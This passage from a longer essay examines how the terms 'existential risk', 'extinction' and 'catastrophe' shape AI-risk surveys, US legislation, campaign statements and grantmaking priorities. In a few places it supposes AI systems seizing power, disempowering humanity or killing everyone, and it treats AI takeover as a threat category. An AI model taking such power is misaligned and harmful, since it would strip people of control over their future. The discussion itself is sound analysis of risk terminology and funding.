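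The confusion is worse in arguments about AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites an article in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. It finds similar confusion among critics such as Joy Buolamwini, whose book *Unmasking AI* objects to the focus on existential risk but moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating them. The paper acknowledges Ord's broader definition but proposes that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of extinction. *Extinction of the human species* warns that it may use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably.

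*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* criticises public debate for often grouping together mass death, the collapse of states, extinction and permanent loss of control, although each needs its own explanation. An AI system could disrupt the world economy without destroying civilisation, and civilisation could collapse without everyone dying. The paper also argues that a low chance of survival is not itself extinction, and that a low chance of recovery doesn't show that a collapse is irreversible. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, by contrast, a sharp enough fall in the chance of recovery is already an existential catastrophe. A newspaper using that definition could accurately report an existential catastrophe even if nobody had died, but nearly all its readers would misunderstand the report.

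### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

The best-known figures for what AI researchers expect come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. They asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered one version of the question, the median was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

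These figures don't show how much of the probability belongs to extinction. One researcher might answer 10 per cent because they see a 9 per cent chance that AI kills everyone and a 1 per cent chance that it takes control but spares people. Another might give the same answer with the two figures reversed. The word "similarly" also requires respondents to judge which kinds of disempowerment are as severe as extinction. Even so, the paper reports the answers under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" Quoting the median as the chance of extinction overstates that chance, unless the typical respondent thought disempowerment without extinction was practically impossible.

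Each participant saw one of three similar versions of the question, one of which added a 100-year limit. The medians were 5 or 10 per cent, and the share of respondents who gave more than 10 per cent ranged from 41.2 to 51.4 per cent. The difference is modest, and part of it may be reasonable because the versions didn't ask exactly the same thing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports stronger objections from some AI researchers, who criticised the framing of the questions and the survey's funding links to effective altruism.

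The combined question began as a check on an older one, which asked researchers for the probabilities of several possible long-run effects of advanced AI. The worst of these was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains that readers might wonder whether this category included many lesser disasters, so in 2022 the organisation added two questions about extinction or similar disempowerment. The medians were again 5 and 10 per cent, and AI Impacts guessed that much of the "extremely bad" category referred to disasters on the level of extinction. That guess about severity is reasonable, but the added questions can't separate extinction from disempowerment either.

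Kestin and Soares put an adapted version of the question to the audience of a public event at Harvard. The median answer before the event was 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap partly to audience members having chosen to attend. But they had also added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, offered ranges instead of letting people type a number, and run their survey more than two years later, after a great deal of progress in AI.

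The extra word alone could make a large difference. Suppose someone thinks unimpeded AI development has a 40 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and that governments have an even chance of stepping in and preventing it. That person should answer 40 per cent if the question specifies unimpeded development and 20 per cent if it doesn't. But the two surveys differed in so many other ways that nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the wording.

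The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and reports "a very different story" from the headlines about existential threats. The two results are compatible, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about something already happening. Open questions also show which dangers come to mind without a prompt, which is why Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put one to about 1,500 British adults in 2024.

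### Asking about extinction separately

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, asked forecasters about catastrophe and extinction separately. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the tournament's forecasts up to 2100, including those of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

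| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophes that stop short of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 9 per cent | 1 per cent | About 8 in 9 |
| Domain experts | 20 per cent | 6 per cent | About 7 in 10 |

The experts' estimate for catastrophe was a little over twice the superforecasters', while their estimate for extinction was six times as high. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone. A single question about "catastrophe or extinction" would have hidden this. Asking both questions still leaves out some futures that longtermists fear, such as a dictator taking permanent control of the world without killing a tenth of its people.

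A survey can also try to cover every existential catastrophe by spelling out the broad definition. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked people who work on long-term risks from AI about the chance that problems with AI would make the overall value of the future "drastically less than it could have been". *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports answers from 44 people, about 38 per cent of those invited.

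This wording sets the baseline, which is what the future could have been worth, but doesn't specify how large a loss must be to count. In the discussion that followed, one reading of "drastically" included a loss of 10 per cent. When a commenter raised a loss of 0.1 per cent, another person replied that it would obviously be very bad, but not quite an existential risk in Bostrom's sense. The commenter would have preferred the survey to name a percentage, and the other person agreed.

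Suppose a respondent expects a 5 per cent chance of extinction, a 10 per cent chance of losing half the future's value and a 25 per cent chance of losing a tenth of it. The right answer to Bensinger's question is then 5 per cent if "drastically" means at least nine-tenths, 15 per cent if it means at least half, and 40 per cent if it means at least a tenth. Nobody knows how much the actual respondents differed in their reading of the word. Many attached caveats to their answers, and Bensinger advised against drawing strong conclusions from the totals.

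Definitions don't explain every gap between surveys. Another commenter compared the results with an earlier poll at a conference on global catastrophic risks, whose attendees gave much lower estimates. They had estimated only the chance that "superintelligent AI" would cause human extinction by 2100. This narrower question would explain the gap only if they believed that such extinctions made up less than a quarter of all existential risk from AI. The commenter thought this unlikely, given what researchers in the field focused on around 2008, and suspected several small causes, such as noise and differences in who chose to answer.

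### How bad people think extinction is

Wording also affects moral judgments. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's comparison between human extinction and a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone but from which humanity recovers. Their 2,507 participants were members of the British and American public and British students. Participants thought people should prevent human extinction, but most did not find it uniquely bad. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species instead of humans.

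The largest change came from asking people to suppose that the future would be extraordinarily long and good. Long-term consequences then became the key consideration for most of them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019). The researchers conclude that lay views about how bad extinction would be may be relatively unstable, partly because the questions are hard and partly because most people haven't thought much about them.

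The study shows that many people who oppose extinction are not thinking about lost potential. It doesn't show that "existential risk" sounds worse than "extinction risk", because the researchers varied the facts people were asked to imagine, not the label. A politician who cites public concern about extinction as support for protecting humanity's potential would be assuming agreement that may not exist. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* gives a practical reason to check whether it does, since people may reject policies if experts and the public see the danger differently.

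### Three definitions in one American law

United States law uses the narrow definition of existential risk. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code, Congress defined it as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

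Congress also defined a combined term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", as threats that might cause the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, or significant harm to human civilisation. This definition doesn't mention extinction. The bill that members of the U.S. Congress had introduced earlier that year differed by referring to harm "at the global scale" and naming human extinction as a possible result. The table shows how the three enacted definitions seem to apply to some examples.

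| Event | Existential risk | Global catastrophic risk | Combined "threats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus could kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A war could destroy civilisation but leave survivors | No | Yes | Yes |
| A harsh dictatorship could rule the world permanently | No | Probably | Probably |
| A comfortable world could give up new technology forever | No | Probably not | Probably not |
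| A cyberattack could destroy one country's power grid | No | Probably not | Yes, read literally |

The Act uses "existential" in more than one sense. An official could truthfully describe the cyberattack as one of the "global catastrophic and existential threats" even though it poses no existential risk as the Act defines it.

The narrow definition may exclude little in practice. The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, a category broad enough to include nuclear war and probably the dictatorship. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out the assessment at RAND, a policy research organisation, and kept the Act's distinction between setting civilisation back and human extinction. The excluded futures are those whose status as catastrophes depends most on a theory of value, such as a contented civilisation that never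 settles space.

Supporters of the legislation used the word "existential" less carefully than Congress did. In *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, the Federation of American Scientists backed a related Senate bill and complained that the country had responded slowly to "these existential threats", meaning pandemics and climate change. COVID-19 was a global catastrophe, but it never threatened to kill everyone.

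### What campaigners ask people to sign

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People could sign it without having a view on space settlement or the value of digital minds. But the word "extinction" excludes a takeover in which AI systems keep people alive, which some signatories may have feared just as much.

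The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence takes a different approach, listing concerns separately in its introduction, including disempowerment, loss of freedom and human extinction. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it is safe. A reader who rejects one concern can see that the others remain. But a list is harder to fit into a headline than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of the book Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a month earlier.

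### The charge that broad definitions borrow the force of extinction

Almost everyone agrees that killing all of humanity would be terrible, but far fewer think the same of a happy civilisation confined to the Earth. Critics of the broad definitions suspect that using one term for both lets longtermists use agreement about the first to gain support for their view of the second. Suppose a report puts existential risk at 20 per cent, made up of a 4 per cent chance of extinction and a 16 per cent chance that people live well but never settle space. A reader who thought the whole 20 per cent was the chance of extinction might support very costly measures, then withdraw that support after seeing the breakdown.

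In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a political version of this criticism against what they call the "Techno-Utopian Approach". They argue that it relies on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions and defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value. (Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond present human limits.) They write that most people don't share these values, yet researchers in the field often speak for humanity as a whole. They also consider the approach undemocratic because it fits the interests of elites who are contributing to the risk.

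Like the complaint about "radical utopianism", the point about representation is a stronger objection to counting a comfortable plateau as an existential catastrophe than to counting a brutal dictatorship as one. Torres similarly called Bostrom's definition "thoroughly normative", but added that this isn't necessarily bad. "Thoroughly" is an overstatement, since Bostrom's criteria for extinction and permanent stagnation are descriptive.

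Torres later wrote a much harsher critique, and the argument in the forum thread *Is existential risk a useless category?* quickly moved beyond definitions. Some of it concerned the claim that a passage in Beckstead's dissertation was white supremacist. The passage said that saving lives in rich countries has larger knock-on effects. The accusation is about how longtermists weigh the lives of people alive today, so choosing between a broad definition of "existential risk" and one limited to extinction doesn't settle it.

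Longtermists have criticised the vocabulary too. In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, the forum user Arepo (2022) objected that an existential catastrophe need not affect anyone's existence or seem catastrophic to anyone alive. If everyone came to believe that a larger population doesn't make the world better, and therefore stayed happily on Earth until the Sun died, their change of mind would count as an existential catastrophe. Arepo strongly favours the view that a larger population does make the world better, but still thought it wrong to build that view into the terminology.

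Arepo would rather ask separately how long civilisation lasts and how good life is while it does, which are the duration and height of Ord's curve. Under this approach, many supposedly permanent states become cases of early extinction. For example, survivors who can never rebuild lose most of their future because they die out on Earth, not because life is hard in the meantime. Arepo admits that this doesn't work for a totalitarian government that rules the universe until the universe ends. This exception matters a great deal because people now fear that kind of lock-in from advanced AI.

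Commenters also disagreed about the word "humanity". Fai thought that it and "future people" draw attention away from animals, and asked why longtermists don't refer to all sentient beings. Pablo replied with Ord's explanation that humans matter in the definition because only they respond to moral arguments, not because only they count. Fai answered that many readers never see such caveats, and compared "humanity" to "mankind", which people replaced because it seemed to leave out women. Pablo conceded the point and added that "humanity's potential" may sound like the value humans could experience, when it means the value they could create.

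Fai's answer applies to broad definitions in general. A careful footnote helps only people who read and accept it, and during the EA Forum's Debate Week one voter read the footnote and chose to ignore it.

### Whether the wording persuades anyone

All this makes misunderstanding likely, but the charge also requires that the misunderstanding increases support. Researchers could test that fairly simply by giving the same forecast to several groups, calling it "extinction" for one and "existential catastrophe" for another, and explaining to a third what the broad term includes. If support were much lower among those who saw the explanation, the critics would have direct evidence. Cremer and Kemp's argument about unrepresentative values doesn't provide it, because people can disagree with a definition without being misled by it.

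In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages about AI on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk was the worst-performing theme. Concern rose when messages dealt with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives.

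The study weakens the charge without refuting it. If extinction doesn't move the public much, a broad term gains little persuasive force from its association with extinction. But the study compared different subjects, not different definitions of one term, and a theme that fails with the public might still persuade officials or donors.

Using a broad term could also reduce support for preventing existential catastrophe. People who hear extinction grouped with a future in which civilization stays comfortable but stops improving may conclude that worrying about either requires wanting as much future wellbeing as possible.

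### Saying "extinction" when that is what one means

The best reason for keeping a broad term is that a narrow one can mislead just as badly. If the 16 per cent in the earlier report were instead the chance of a permanent dictatorship that keeps most people miserable, reporting only the 4 per cent chance of extinction would leave out most of the danger. If two outcomes are about equally bad and equally preventable, people planning for the future need some way to refer to both. Greaves observes that discussions of managing risks from new technologies increasingly use the idea of existential catastrophe.

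This is a reason to have the category, but not to use its name where listeners will take it to mean something else. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people to say "extinction" when that is what they mean. Michael Aird repeats the advice in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, and warns that using "existential risk" for extinction alone causes confusion and lets the concept drift. *Examining Popular Arguments* proposes reserving "existential risk" mainly for extinction. The two proposals conflict over what to call the wider category, but both are compatible with using "extinction" to mean extinction.

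The advice doesn't include a plain word for the other outcomes, but speakers can usually name them, as in "extinction or a permanent dictatorship", and keep "existential catastrophe" for readers who have the definition in front of them. Survey designers could likewise ask first for the chance that AI kills everyone, and then for the chance that people survive but permanently lose control. Adding the two answers would still give the combined figure that Grace and colleagues collected.

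## How the definitions affect funding

Grantmakers also have to put the outcomes they care about into words. Applicants use the wording to decide whether to apply, and staff use it to decide which of a project's benefits count.

### One proposal under four remits

Suppose a group of lawyers asks for $300,000 to draft a model law on the legal status of digital minds. The law would protect AI systems that might be conscious, and it would expire after 20 years unless legislators renewed it. Suppose also that everyone agrees the project would do 100 units of good in expectation:

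- 10 units come from making it less likely that AI systems kill everyone, since systems with legal protection have less reason to seize power.
- 30 units come from making it less likely that the future permanently consists of digital minds living in misery.
- 60 units come from improving the treatment of digital minds in futures that would be fairly good anyway.

Four funders each require 50 units for a grant of this size, and each counts only the benefits within its remit.

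A funder concerned with extinction counts 10 units and declines. If it used the definition of extinction from the EA Forum's Debate Week, it might count nothing, because the AI systems would survive.

A funder concerned with existential risk counts 40 units and also declines. But suppose 15 of the remaining 60 units come from avoiding futures that lose just over half their value. If the threshold for existential catastrophe were a loss of 50 per cent of value instead of 90, the same funder would count 55 units and pay.

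Whether a funder concerned with global catastrophe pays depends on who can be harmed. This funder counts 10 units if only harm to people matters, and 40 if harm to digital minds matters too. A funder concerned with the long-term future counts all 100 units and pays.

In practice, the lawyers could rewrite the proposal for each funder. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) contains several of the arguments they would need. Rights to good treatment and to payment would give AI systems less reason to take over, and having to pay them would slow AI development. The same rights would be good in themselves if AI systems have moral status. MacAskill also thinks people don't yet know enough to settle such rights permanently, which supports the 20-year limit. Experienced applicants can probably choose the argument that suits the funder, so a narrow remit may mainly exclude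 people who don't know which argument to use.

The first 10 units could also be negative. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on digital minds (2026) warns that too much sympathy for AI models could block steps to reduce risks. A funder concerned only with extinction might then oppose a law that the long-term funder supports.

### How grantmakers describe their scope

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, divides its work on global catastrophic risks mainly between a fund for AI and a fund for biosecurity. A third fund, which has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million, covers other global catastrophic risk work. Its page, *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, defines these risks by the "severe or even irreversible harm" they could do to people worldwide. The harm need not be permanent, so the definition includes many disasters far from existential. Read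 literally, though, it excludes harm to digital minds.

The lawyers would do better to approach the AI fund. It aims to help society prepare for major advances in AI as well as to reduce the risk of global catastrophe, according to ResearchConnect's grant listing, *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*. A model law could help society prepare without preventing any catastrophe.

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, between 2017 and its closure in 2026. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes the fund's remit as "broadly longtermist", but adds that in recent years it had mostly supported work on AI risk. Its successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, gives priority to reducing global catastrophic risks through AI safety and governance. It will also consider "flourishing futures" and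 digital sentience, but expects these to be a small minority of its grants. The model law might fall under either the priority areas or this smaller group, since the priority areas include governance after artificial general intelligence arrives.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the broadest mission of the four, to support the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. That would include digital minds if they can feel. The fund organises the evaluation of applications but doesn't make grants itself. The investor Jaan Tallinn provides the money, an estimated $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

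Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs its own funds. Its *Grantmaking* page gives its purpose as influencing the long-term future for the better, but the three areas listed there are AI catastrophe, nuclear war and biological threats. Its home page, *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, says its work aims to reduce the risk of a major global catastrophe. The first statement suggests a much wider range of grants than the second.

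Longview's 2026 call on digital minds, however, fits the lawyers' project exactly. It explicitly covers the legal position of AI systems, because Longview thinks society may soon make lasting choices about their place in it. Typical grants are $50,000 to $2 million. The ideal applicant for a project grant understands how digital minds relate to "AI-related catastrophic risk", but for research fellowships the phrase is "AI-related existential risk". The two criteria are otherwise almost identical, so Longview probably didn't intend a distinction.

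None of these scope statements uses existential risk as its boundary, so the exact threshold for an existential catastrophe probably determines few grants directly. It may matter more indirectly, through research and arguments that influence funders' priorities.

### Where grants for institutions and freedom end up

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a main track and two specialised ones, Freedom and Fairness, each with its own evaluators. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* explains that the political left and right tend to champion different values, so a panel that seeks consensus may neglect values that would benefit everyone. The table shows how much each track's evaluators recommended for four organisations in 2025, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The last column comes from a simulated evaluator that averages the views of all the others.

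| Organisation | Total | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $195,000 | 0 | 0 | $195,000 | 0 |
| Effective Institutions Project | $378,000 | $22,000 | $356,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Forethought | $103,000 | $66,000 | $6,000 | $17,000 | $14,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,607,000 | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows suggest that work on democracy and institutions went through the specialised tracks, while Forethought's research on better futures mostly went through the main one. But the track labels are unreliable. In the fourth row, 97 per cent of the money recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, came from Freedom evaluators. Those evaluators recommended $13.99 million in total, although applications aimed at freedom alone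 received only $1.11 million. The organisers acknowledge that evaluators often crossed between tracks, which made the distinctions "less meaningful". Counting all the Freedom money as spending on improving futures in which humanity survives would greatly overestimate that spending.

In its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026), Longview Philanthropy asks for work on how AI could give a small group lasting control over everyone else, and treats AI safety as an adjacent issue. Longview fears that the resulting regime could last for many generations. Applicants have to explain how their work would make such control less likely or less severe, but they don't have to show that the regime would destroy 50 or 90 per cent of the future's value.

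### How neglected better surviving futures are

MacAskill and Trammell estimated in 2025 that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, in terms of money and labour adjusted for quality. They call this "just a rough guesstimate" and don't base it on a tally of spending.

MacAskill and Trammell argue mainly from what people would be willing to pay. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. By that measure, Americans together would pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. As the danger becomes more obvious, some of that willingness should turn into actual spending. MacAskill and Trammell see no comparable demand for putting distant star systems to their best use, or for making a misaligned AI's future somewhat better after it has killed everyone.

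This argument shows that people will pay to avoid being killed, so it supports the estimate best if "survival" means avoiding extinction. A comfortable world that gives up new technology forever is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, but few people would pay much to prevent it. A permanent dictatorship may count as a failure of flourishing in the survival and flourishing model, yet many people already want to prevent one, as MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge. How much people will pay depends on how bad an outcome would be for them, not on whether it counts as an existential catastrophe.

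Moving that boundary can greatly change the estimate. Suppose funders spend $100 million a year on preventing extinction and AI takeover, $8 million on preventing permanent dictatorship and $2 million on other ways of improving surviving futures. Survival receives 10 times as much money as flourishing if work on dictatorship counts as flourishing, and 54 times as much if it counts as survival. The spending is the same in both cases, and both ratios fall within the published range.

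A funder can avoid much of this difficulty by looking at narrower problems. MacAskill and Trammell point out that many people work against autocracy but very few work on preventing military coups that AI makes possible. That observation is useful whether or not the resulting regime would count as an existential catastrophe.

### Grand challenges

*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes using "grand challenges" to set priorities. A grand challenge is an event around which people's decisions change the future's expected value by at least 0.1 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi's examples include the rights of digital beings, the governance of space, and the institutions in place during the transition to a world with artificial general intelligence. Like Beckstead's proposal to consider all trajectory changes, this approach can include permanent improvements that are too small to count as avoiding a catastrophe.

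The legal status of digital minds could easily qualify. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the first laws on the subject become permanent, and that good laws would make the future 4 per cent better than bad ones. The choice between them then changes the future's expected value by 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.2 per cent, even though neither set of laws comes close to causing an existential catastrophe.

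The 50 or 90 per cent threshold that Greaves suggests applies to the loss if an event happens, while the new threshold, which is hundreds of times lower, applies to the difference that people's decisions make. Some existential risks are therefore not grand challenges. If an asteroid has a one in a million chance of killing everyone this century, it is an existential risk under every definition, but a perfect defence would raise the future's expected value by only about 0.0001 per cent. That gain is a thousand times too small for the asteroid to be a grand challenge.

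The proposal still has a threshold, but a funder loses less by ignoring a single event that falls below it. A funder that considers only losses above 50 per cent might ignore an event that would destroy 49 per cent of the future's value. One that considers only grand challenges gives up less than 0.1 per cent of expected value for each event it ignores. However, small omissions can add up, and whether something counts as a grand challenge depends on how people divide the subject. If laws on the welfare of AI systems and laws on their property each affect expected value by 0.06 per cent, neither is a grand challenge alone, but the two are if counted together.

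The lower threshold is also harder to apply. To decide whether digital rights matter by 0.05 or 0.2 per cent, people have to estimate how likely the first laws are to last and how much better one set of laws would be than another. Reasonable estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

A funder couldn't choose between grants using even a precise figure, because the figure covers everyone's decisions and a grant influences only a few of them. Cheap asteroid defence could be a better use of $1 million than work on a grand challenge that governments will settle without listening to anyone the funder could support. The category is more useful for deciding which subjects to investigate than for choosing between proposals.

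### Two dangers of a broad label

A broad label can hide how little money goes to work that doesn't concern extinction. Donors to the Long-Term Future Fund might have assumed that much of the fund's money went to preventing dictatorship or improving moral values, when in recent years most of it had gone to AI risk. EA Funds has made this misunderstanding less likely for the new fund by saying in advance that non-extinction work will be a small part of it, and by promising quarterly reports that break down spending by cause.

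A broad label can also let supporters of almost any cause claim existential importance for it. In its 2026 round on human self-enhancement, the Survival and Flourishing Fund quotes the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, then argues that more intelligent humans could keep pace with AI. In its round on animal welfare, the Fund suggests that how people treat animals now may shape how AI systems treat all sentient life. Both arguments could be right, but supporters of better schools or cleaner air could offer similar ones. If such an argument has four steps, and each has a one in ten chance of holding given the steps before it, the whole argument has a one in 10,000 chance of holding.

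Reviewers can guard against this by asking what the work is for. A commenter on Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* tentatively declined to endorse Longview's Digital Sentience Fund because they expected it to support miscellaneous research that didn't start from the aim of preventing an AI takeover, or of making the long-term future go well if no takeover happens.

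Hidden neglect seems the more serious danger, because reviewers can question a weak claim in an application but can't assess a project that nobody proposes. Coefficient Giving describes large gaps in work on advanced AI, such as projects to improve the specifications for how models should behave, and in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* it blames these gaps mainly on a lack of promising applications. Narrow scope statements might discourage people from applying, but there may also be too few people with the right skills.

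Evidence that definitions change where money goes is lacking. The change from the Long-Term Future Fund to the Transformative AI Fund is a poor test of this, because the team also changed, and the old managers left partly because they had other work and wanted fewer legal constraints. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that a second public fund for catastrophic risks, Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, is closing. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* says this is because running a public fund takes sustained attention and Longview is better suited to advising major donors.

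The closest thing to direct evidence is a statement by EA Funds that discussions such as those during the EA Forum's debate weeks informed the new fund's approach to areas beyond catastrophic risk. EA Funds doesn't say which debates mattered or how much money they affected. Grantmakers publicly list many of the projects they support, but outsiders rarely learn which proposals they rejected, or whether they did so because of the subject or the quality.
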